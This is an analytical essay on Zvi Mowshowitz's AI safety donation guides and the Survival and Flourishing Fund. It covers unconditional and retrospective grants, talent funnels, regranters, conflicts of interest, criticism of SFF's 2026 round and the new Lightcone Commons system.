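Mowshowitz dislikes grant applications because they take time and because constantly having to justify their work pushes people toward projects that are easy to explain. He thinks this is worst for the "creatives and nerds" who do much of the best work. He suggests that donors who know someone who would do great things if freed from money worries give that person an unconditional grant, large enough that they don't have to think about reasonable expenses.

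His main example is his own blog, whose anonymous donors share their opinions but, he says, never try to influence his decisions. He also mentions Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI who was living so cheaply that it hurt his productivity. Gwern quickly received support after describing this on a podcast. Manifund reports a similar case involving ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology. ChinaTalk was part-time when $38,000 in grants let its founder do less paid consulting, and it now has five full-time staff.

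These are all success stories, and people rarely write about grants that achieved little. An unconditional grant gives up the usual means of catching such failures, so the donor has to rely on knowing the recipient well, which brings back the insider problem. Anonymous support is also a problem when the recipient advises the public, because readers can't check what interests the donors might have. Mowshowitz does disclose that the Good Ancestor Foundation, which he recommends with high confidence, helps handle the funding for his work.

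Retrospective funding pays for work that someone has already done, and is meant to encourage bigger risks. A normal grant covers a project's costs whether the result is modest or extraordinary, and the recipient then has to apply again. Mowshowitz wants people who make large contributions to be able to expect a reward.

For that to work, the rewards would have to be very large. If a project costs $100,000, has a 5% chance of great success, and is rewarded only if it succeeds, the reward has to be $2 million for the project to break even on average. If donors reward just one success in four, it has to be $8 million. Mowshowitz found in 2024 that there was little enthusiasm for offering rewards at the scale required. A single donor can't do much to change people's incentives either, since people will take more risks only if they expect donors in general to pay.

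Retrospective funding also gives nothing to people whose risky projects fail. Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, argues that job and funding incentives are biased against ambitious AI safety research, and thanks the people who tried it without success. Experts don't always agree on what has succeeded, either. In a reply to Braun, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris wrote that mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI models compute their outputs, had probably been bad for the field, because its researchers could have done something more useful. Mowshowitz has high confidence in Timaeus and Simplex, which both do interpretability research. Retrospective funding also creates a safety problem, because a reckless project that happens to turn out well would earn as much as a careful one.

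A more modest version of the idea is easier to defend. Mowshowitz suggests giving people with an exceptional record more freedom to choose their next project, without making them prove their cost-effectiveness again every year. A good record is evidence about future work, and each review takes time on both sides.

### Don't train people nobody can pay

In 2024, Mowshowitz was skeptical of nearly all talent funnels. He asked why one would train more people to join good organizations when so many of those organizations needed money. He thought there was enough talent but too few ways to use it. In 2021, with money to spare, he had asked Emergent Ventures India, which gives small grants to promising individuals, to apply to SFF, and then funded it.

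He makes an exception for leaders and managers, who he thinks are scarce in both charities and startups. This fits the rest of his argument, because most of the organizations in the guide were trying to grow, and one that doubles its staff needs people who can run it. Another junior researcher mainly adds a salary to fund, while a good manager makes the existing researchers and donations more useful.

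By 2025 he was less skeptical of talent funnels. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic would soon be able to sell shares and give away a lot of money, and people who started training now might be ready when it arrived. He also expected AI companies to hire nearly every strong safety candidate they could find, but he worried that a program meant to supply safety researchers could instead supply people who make AI more capable. He still guessed that talent funnels received a larger share of the money than was ideal.

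Much of the new money depends on the stock market. In September, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that the next wave of funding was waiting for two companies to go public. Anthropic had done so by late November, according to *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026). In that piece, Austin Chen, who leads Manifund, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose, say, 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted had got an estimate of 10% from Claude and would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that major funders such as Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz are also heavily exposed to AI. If he is right, a crash would shrink several sources of AI safety money at once, and people might finish training for AI safety jobs just as those jobs disappeared.

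Those who want to spend more on talent see a different shortage. Manifund argues that everyone expects a lot of money from AI company employees but that there are too few good opportunities to spend it on. Sharp, in *Building the Talent Market to Meet New Philanthropic Ambitions*, argues for using new AI wealth to enlarge philanthropy's own pool of talent. Mowshowitz, by contrast, saw no lack of opportunities in mid-2026. These views could both be right if there is plenty to fund at today's scale but too little at ten times that scale. The value of training would then depend on how much money arrives and when.

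His comments on particular programs suggest a more practical test, which is where the graduates go and who pays them. He likes the Institute for Law and AI Risk because it gives small stipends to academics who already have salaries. He considers Principles of Intelligence a better bet than many similar programs because it starts with fairly senior people, most of whom then find positions that need no further charitable support. In 2024 he was also keener on programs that could place people in government. A program whose graduates mostly apply to SFF is harder to justify.

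There seems to be no shortage of applicants. Mowshowitz calls the people joining MATS outstanding. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg describes applying for AI safety positions for several months, mostly without success. One person's experience is weak evidence, but it fits Mowshowitz's view that the field has more willing people than places for them.

### Let someone else choose

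Mowshowitz accepts that many donors won't have time to follow all this advice. Although he ruled out regranters within SFF, he says they save outside donors time and can make small, well-chosen grants. The 2025 edition adds that they protect donors from fundraising pitches, as SFF does for Tallinn, though the pitches then go to someone else. People known to be giving money away may also stop hearing honest opinions. In 2026, Mowshowitz worried that becoming an evaluator for Lightcone Commons would do this to him, though he had not noticed it happening at SFF.

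The drawback of giving through a regranter is that the donor adopts someone else's theory of impact. Mowshowitz wrote that year that new donors would by default give much of their money to safe, legible charities, or to bureaucratic regranters that tend to make the same mistakes as each other. So when he recommends regranters, he means particular people, and choosing a regranter matters about as much as choosing a charity would.

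Some of the options suit only large donors. SFF asks funders who want to join a round for at least $250,000, and Longview Philanthropy advises people who give more than $1 million a year. Manifund aims its program at donors who earn to give and can spare $50,000 or more a year, and asks for 5% of each donation toward its costs.

Mowshowitz has the most doubts about the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which makes grants of thousands to hundreds of thousands of dollars, mostly to individuals working on existential risk from AI. He thinks a decent proportion of its past grants look good, but he doesn't know whether its process is accurate or fair, favors insiders, or pushes applicants toward standardized projects. He also wonders whether some people take the money and do nothing, and whether the fund's next grants would be much worse than its average ones. The LTFF estimates that an application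 takes one or two hours to write, but Mowshowitz points out that this excludes the time needed to form a plan, and that people may have to reapply every year. He recommends the fund only to donors who also want to strengthen the institutions of effective altruism.

Most of these questions apply to any grantmaker. He admits that SFF also favors insiders, yet he has high confidence in it, perhaps because he has seen it from the inside. In 2025 he raised his confidence in the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which split off from the LTFF, from medium to high after hearing about its plans in private. His low rating for the LTFF mostly reflects what he doesn't know, and a donor who knows its managers could reasonably disagree.

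Oliver Habryka, who has helped make grants at both funds, offers some support for this kind of work. He says that many of the most effective grants are small, and that applicants are hard to evaluate because they have a strong incentive to oversell themselves.

Manifund has tried to measure its results. In August 2023, four of its regrantors gave Timaeus its first funding, $143,000 in total. Timaeus later merged with another organization, Resolution, and received $160 million, the largest AI safety grant Coefficient Giving has made. Manifund treats its early grant like an investor's stake and calculates that the stake is now worth 53 times as much, or $7.6 million, which is more than the $5.2 million Manifund has spent on all its regranting.

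The calculation measures how much money Timaeus went on to raise, not how much good it has done, and Manifund picked the example knowing how it turned out. The example does show that part-time grantmakers can find a project well before the largest funders want to fund it. But the four grantmakers were hardly outsiders. One, Ryan Kidd, helps lead MATS, and Mowshowitz lists another, Evan Hubinger, as an adviser to Timaeus.

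## How far can a donor rely on the list, and how was it received?

### The evidence behind a rating

Mowshowitz tells readers to assume he gave an organization less attention than a large donation deserves, unless he already knew it from elsewhere. In 2024 he read most of the applications only once, and his phone calls lasted 30 to 60 minutes. SFF expects recommenders to spend 30 hours on a round, which would allow about nine minutes for each of the 200-odd applications in 2026. Mowshowitz says he has consistently spent more than 30 hours, sometimes several times that, but still felt short of time in 2026 even though he had evaluated many of the applicants before.

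The latest edition of the guide came out before that round, however, and draws on rounds with fewer proposals. Recommenders had about 120 proposals in 2025, which works out to 15 minutes per proposal over the expected 30 hours. Even if Mowshowitz spent three times that long, he would have averaged 45 minutes per proposal.

That is probably enough to find out whether competent people are doing the work they describe, but finding out how much difference a group makes takes far longer. Many of his comments confirm only the first. For example, he writes that he can verify that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, is "the real deal".

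The confidence label also doesn't show how he learned what he knows. These are some of the reasons he gives in the 2025 edition:

| Organization | What it does | Confidence | What he had to go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Forecasts AI development | High | He has played its tabletop wargame several times |
| Palisade Research | Demonstrates AI dangers to decision makers | High | He has watched several demonstrations |
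| Intelligence Rising | Runs role-playing exercises about AI | High | He has read the rules and heard good reports, but has never played |
| CORAL | Studies the mathematics of intelligence | High | He believes in the work, but chose not to spend time on the theory |
| AI Safety Camp | Trains newcomers on real projects | High | Everyone he hears from praises it |
| AI Safety Cape Town | Builds a research community in South Africa | Low | One person he trusts strongly endorsed it |
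| International Association for Safe and Ethical AI | Runs conferences and supports research and policy work | Low | He did not investigate closely |

Secondhand praise can be good evidence, but in a small field the people giving it often know each other. Mowshowitz reports high praise for Timaeus from three researchers, one of whom, Evan Hubinger, also advises the organization and was among its first funders. Mowshowitz didn't have the extra time he would have needed to assess an unknown group with nobody to vouch for it.

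Private information is even harder for a reader to weigh. Even Mowshowitz knows about only some of the Center for AI Safety's non-public achievements. A donor can instead ask whether the public record alone would justify the gift. For the Effective Institutions Project, that record includes a write-up by Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving. For the Foundation for American Innovation, it includes Samuel Hammond's opposition to a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, which carried some risk for someone working on the political right.

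### What a list of good picks leaves out

Mowshowitz does not publish negative verdicts. He silently omits groups he considers a poor use of the next dollar, as well as any he expects his full opinion would not help. He acknowledges that a group's absence is some evidence about it, but he doesn't intend it as a criticism.

Mowshowitz promises to remove any organization that asks, so the harshest comments are the most likely to disappear. Some criticism remains, mostly under low ratings. He worries that Pour Demain, which works on European policy for biological risks, is a small operation "trying to do far too much". His main comment on the Stanford Existential Risk Initiative, which recruits students, is that supporting it beats giving unrestricted money to your old university. Comments like these are often more useful to a donor than the ratings.

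The list doesn't include warnings that an organization does harm. This is a serious gap for policy groups, which can be effective at the wrong thing. Mowshowitz leaves out such criticism because it would lead to many debates with the charities concerned. He offers to correct errors, but says that in most cases he has no time to debate an entry.

### His conflicts of interest

Mowshowitz discloses a conflict of interest, or an obvious personal stake, in five of the 2025 entries:

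- Balsa Research, which he leads. He doesn't intend to take a salary from it unless donations become much larger and donors understand that he might.
- His own blog. He says it is fully funded and that readers should feel no pressure to give.
- Lightcone Infrastructure, his top pick. It publishes his writing on LessWrong, and he has long relationships with everyone involved.
- The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning skills and used to be Lightcone's umbrella organization. He sits on its board.
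- The Good Ancestor Foundation, which helps handle the funding for his writing.

All five have high confidence ratings, compared with a little under half of the entries overall. People tend to work with organizations they already admire, so this doesn't show that the ratings are biased. Mowshowitz says he joined CFAR's board because he thought it was worth his time and because its leader, Anna Salamon, asked him. He also makes grants through Manifund but rates it medium, so he doesn't favor every group he has ties to.

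When Mowshowitz has a conflict of interest, he states it next to the recommendation and leaves the reader to discount for it. He doesn't lower the rating or ask someone else to write the entry. A donor can partly make up for this by looking for support from people without the same ties. Lightcone has some support of this kind, since nearly all of SFF's 2025 recommendation for it came from outside his freedom track. But Lightcone also helped build SFF's software, so those recommenders may have had some connection to it.

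Mowshowitz has since gained a new financial interest as an evaluator for Lightcone Commons. He receives 2% of the money he directs, which would be $60,000 on $3 million. He states both the role and the fee in his July post encouraging funders to join.

### What became of earlier picks

The AI Futures Project, one of Mowshowitz's favorite applications in 2024, later published *AI 2027*. He says that the US vice president read the scenario and took it seriously, and that public discussion is much better as a result. That would be a remarkable return on a small budget, but Mowshowitz is judging his own recommendation. It is also much easier to establish that a politician read something than that it changed a decision. One reader of the first edition doubted another part of his case, asking whether any former OpenAI employees had revealed anything important in the months since the company released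 them from their non-disparagement agreements.

Timaeus has had more independent confirmation, because Coefficient Giving, a large funder with its own staff, later thought highly enough of the group to give it a grant. The grant doesn't settle whether interpretability research makes AI safer.

The guide doesn't always follow up on its picks. The second edition drops the Center for AI Policy without explanation, so someone who donated because of its high rating in 2024 can't learn there whether Mowshowitz changed his mind, whether the group asked to be left out, or whether it still needed money. One sentence on each discontinued pick would make his record much easier to judge, though it would be hard to reconcile with his promise to remove organizations on request.

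### Criticism of the fund in 2026

The most detailed criticism of SFF is *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), by a first-time recommender in the fund's 2026 round whom a colleague in the comments calls Zach. He thinks the fund does much more good than harm, but that its grants achieve only "probably over half of the value" a better system would get from the same budget. At the low end of this estimate, the $34.33 million recommended in 2025 would have done about as much good as $17 million allocated well. The estimate is Zach's personal judgment, based on past rounds, general reasoning and guesses about the 2026 grants, which the funders had not yet decided.

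Many of his complaints are about time. SFF asked recommenders to spend an hour glancing at 150 to 200 applications and scoring their interest in each, or about 20 seconds per application. Zach found this impossible. The applications were so long that he thinks he read none in full, and recommenders often worked from AI summaries.

Other criticisms are about what recommenders know. Most had never done the job before. Nobody is responsible for following a charity from one year to the next, and recommenders lack much of what professional grantmakers know about particular groups. Zach also thinks they pay too little attention to how soon a charity will run out of money and whether Good Ventures would fund it anyway.

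He also doubts that the value curves always reflect what people think. For every applicant, one experienced colleague's curves initially gave no value to money beyond $1.7 million. The colleague changed some of them after Zach disagreed. A recommender who thought this might refer to them replied that the figure made more sense in context, but endorsed the criticism overall. That recommender had a further concern but, at SFF's suggestion, was waiting to write about it until the fund settled a policy in September.

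The main problems for applicants were a very long form and a five-month wait for a decision, in a round that runs once a year. But the form seemed easy to one commenter compared with applications to the US National Institutes of Health, which can exceed 100 pages.

Ethan, who runs Survival and Flourishing Corp, replied with several corrections. Recommenders had to skim all of the roughly 200 proposals, but needed to form opinions on only 50. Thirty hours across 50 proposals is 36 minutes each, before subtracting time for skimming and meetings. Staff had written the confusing short names that Zach attributed to AI. Projects that couldn't wait five months could seek speculation grants, and granters approved more than $8 million of these in April and May. Ethan also argued that a shorter form would attract more low-effort applications, leaving less attention for the good ones. He accepted that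 the software doesn't consistently meet a high standard, and planned to interview recommenders after the round.

The reply does little to answer the complaints about missing information and inaccurate curves, which matter more to an outside donor than software bugs do. Mowshowitz considers Zach's specific criticisms valid but still views the process positively overall. He adds that the procedures made recommenders return to every application several times to little purpose, and that a single curve had to express many conflicting considerations. With so many applications to keep track of, he writes, the process "was clearly breaking down".

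The criticism applies more to SFF's grants than to Mowshowitz's ratings. A badly drawn curve can change how much METR receives, but not what he writes about it. So a donor shouldn't read much into the exact size of an SFF grant. The shortage of time and information affects both the grants and the ratings.

### Lightcone Commons

Zach hoped that a new system from Oliver Habryka would do better, and that SFF's funders would switch to it if it did. Habryka (2026) launched it in *Lightcone Commons* with changes that address the overload. Applicants have to complete only four sections and can edit their answers later. Rounds run every three months. Evaluators can skip subject areas they don't know and recommend organizations that never applied. For urgent cases, funders can give chosen people a budget to make grants immediately, and the next round may reimburse those grants.

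Habryka expected the first round to give out $15 million to $25 million. Jaan Tallinn tentatively offered $10 million, on condition that others matched it. Dustin Moskovitz was listed for about $5 million, and two anonymous donors for at least $5 million between them. The Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund planned to give about $2 million each.

When funders want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in total. If one is giving $3 million and another $1 million, and both want a project to have $100,000, they pay $75,000 and $25,000. If the smaller funder thinks the project should have $150,000, it pays the extra $50,000 alone. This removes much of the reason to wait for someone else to give first.

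Habryka estimates that a funder who already has a trusted evaluator needs only two or three hours, while choosing among unfamiliar evaluators takes about ten and choosing charities directly takes about 50. The last figure is more than SFF expects from its own recommenders.

The design has drawbacks too. If evaluators read only what interests them, an unusual project may go unread. Because the fee is 2% of the money moved, an evaluator earns the same $2,000 from ten grants of $10,000 as from one grant of $100,000, probably for much more work. That could discourage the small grants that Habryka values. Some evaluators, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI and Habryka himself, also help lead organizations that raise money from the same donors. As at SFF, a single enthusiast can fund something that everyone else thinks is harmful, though other evaluators can argue against it in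 front of the funders, who see most of the evaluations before committing any money.

The dollar amounts above are plans from July. Lightcone Commons has since announced that the first round's grants are decided and has published a report on them.

### How readers responded

Comments on the first edition were mostly friendly, and several improved it. One reader couldn't find a website or any way to donate to Daniel Kokotajlo's project, then called the Scenario Project. Another responded to the suggestion that Roman Yampolskiy was planning a PhD by pointing out that he is a tenured professor, so presumably he wasn't. The 2025 entry says he wants to support PhD students. A reader who couldn't afford to give on this scale still found the post useful as a who's who of the field.

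Orthogonal caused the most disagreement. One commenter seconded the recommendation and hoped to work there someday. Another had stopped following the group after concluding that its members were confused about basic mathematics, including what an expected value is. A third, who had dealt with the group, said its members had improved a lot and their odd notation made their work hard to follow. Mowshowitz kept his high rating of the group in 2025. A donor who can't judge the mathematics has little to rely on here except these conflicting opinions.

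When he introduced Lightcone Commons, one reader wondered whether an organization that often seemed close to bankruptcy was a good choice to coordinate other people's giving. Another asked whether applicants should study what effective altruists usually fund, or whether that would be gaming the system. His 2021 advice to applicants had raised a similar question.

### Has the guide moved money?

The guide's reception was generally warm, and at least one reader commented that they wanted to donate because of it, but there is no public evidence of how much people have donated as a result.

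Balsa's income rose in 2025, but this doesn't show that the guide brought in donations. In a letter Mowshowitz published, his colleague Jennifer Chen reported that Balsa received $280,000 that year, compared with about $100,000 in a typical year. She wrote that enough money to expand arrived in late 2025, around the time of the guide's second edition, but she didn't say who gave it or why. Many people donate late in the year, and Mowshowitz also helps Balsa raise money in other ways. The whole increase could have come from one large donor who had never read the guide.

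SFF's grants can't be used to measure the guide's effect either. Mowshowitz helped decide some of them before he published his recommendations, so the grants partly reflect the same judgment as the guide. To find out what the guide adds, charities would have to ask new donors how they heard of the charity and whether they would have given anyway.

### Other guides

GiveWell recommends a small number of global health charities and publishes its cost-effectiveness calculations, so readers who disagree with an assumption can change it and see how the result changes. Mowshowitz covers 82 organizations and gives no such figures, so readers who disagree with his reasons can't recalculate his ratings. Such figures would be hard to produce for most of the organizations, since nobody can count the disasters that a policy paper or a piece of mathematics prevented.

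Ben Hoskin, an investor whom Habryka would like to recruit as an evaluator, wrote annual reviews of AI safety charities that compared each organization's research with its budget. Readers could look up the same papers and form their own view. This method works well for research groups but misses most of what a lobbying group or a conference venue does. Mowshowitz's contacts and private conversations are most useful for evaluating organizations of that kind.
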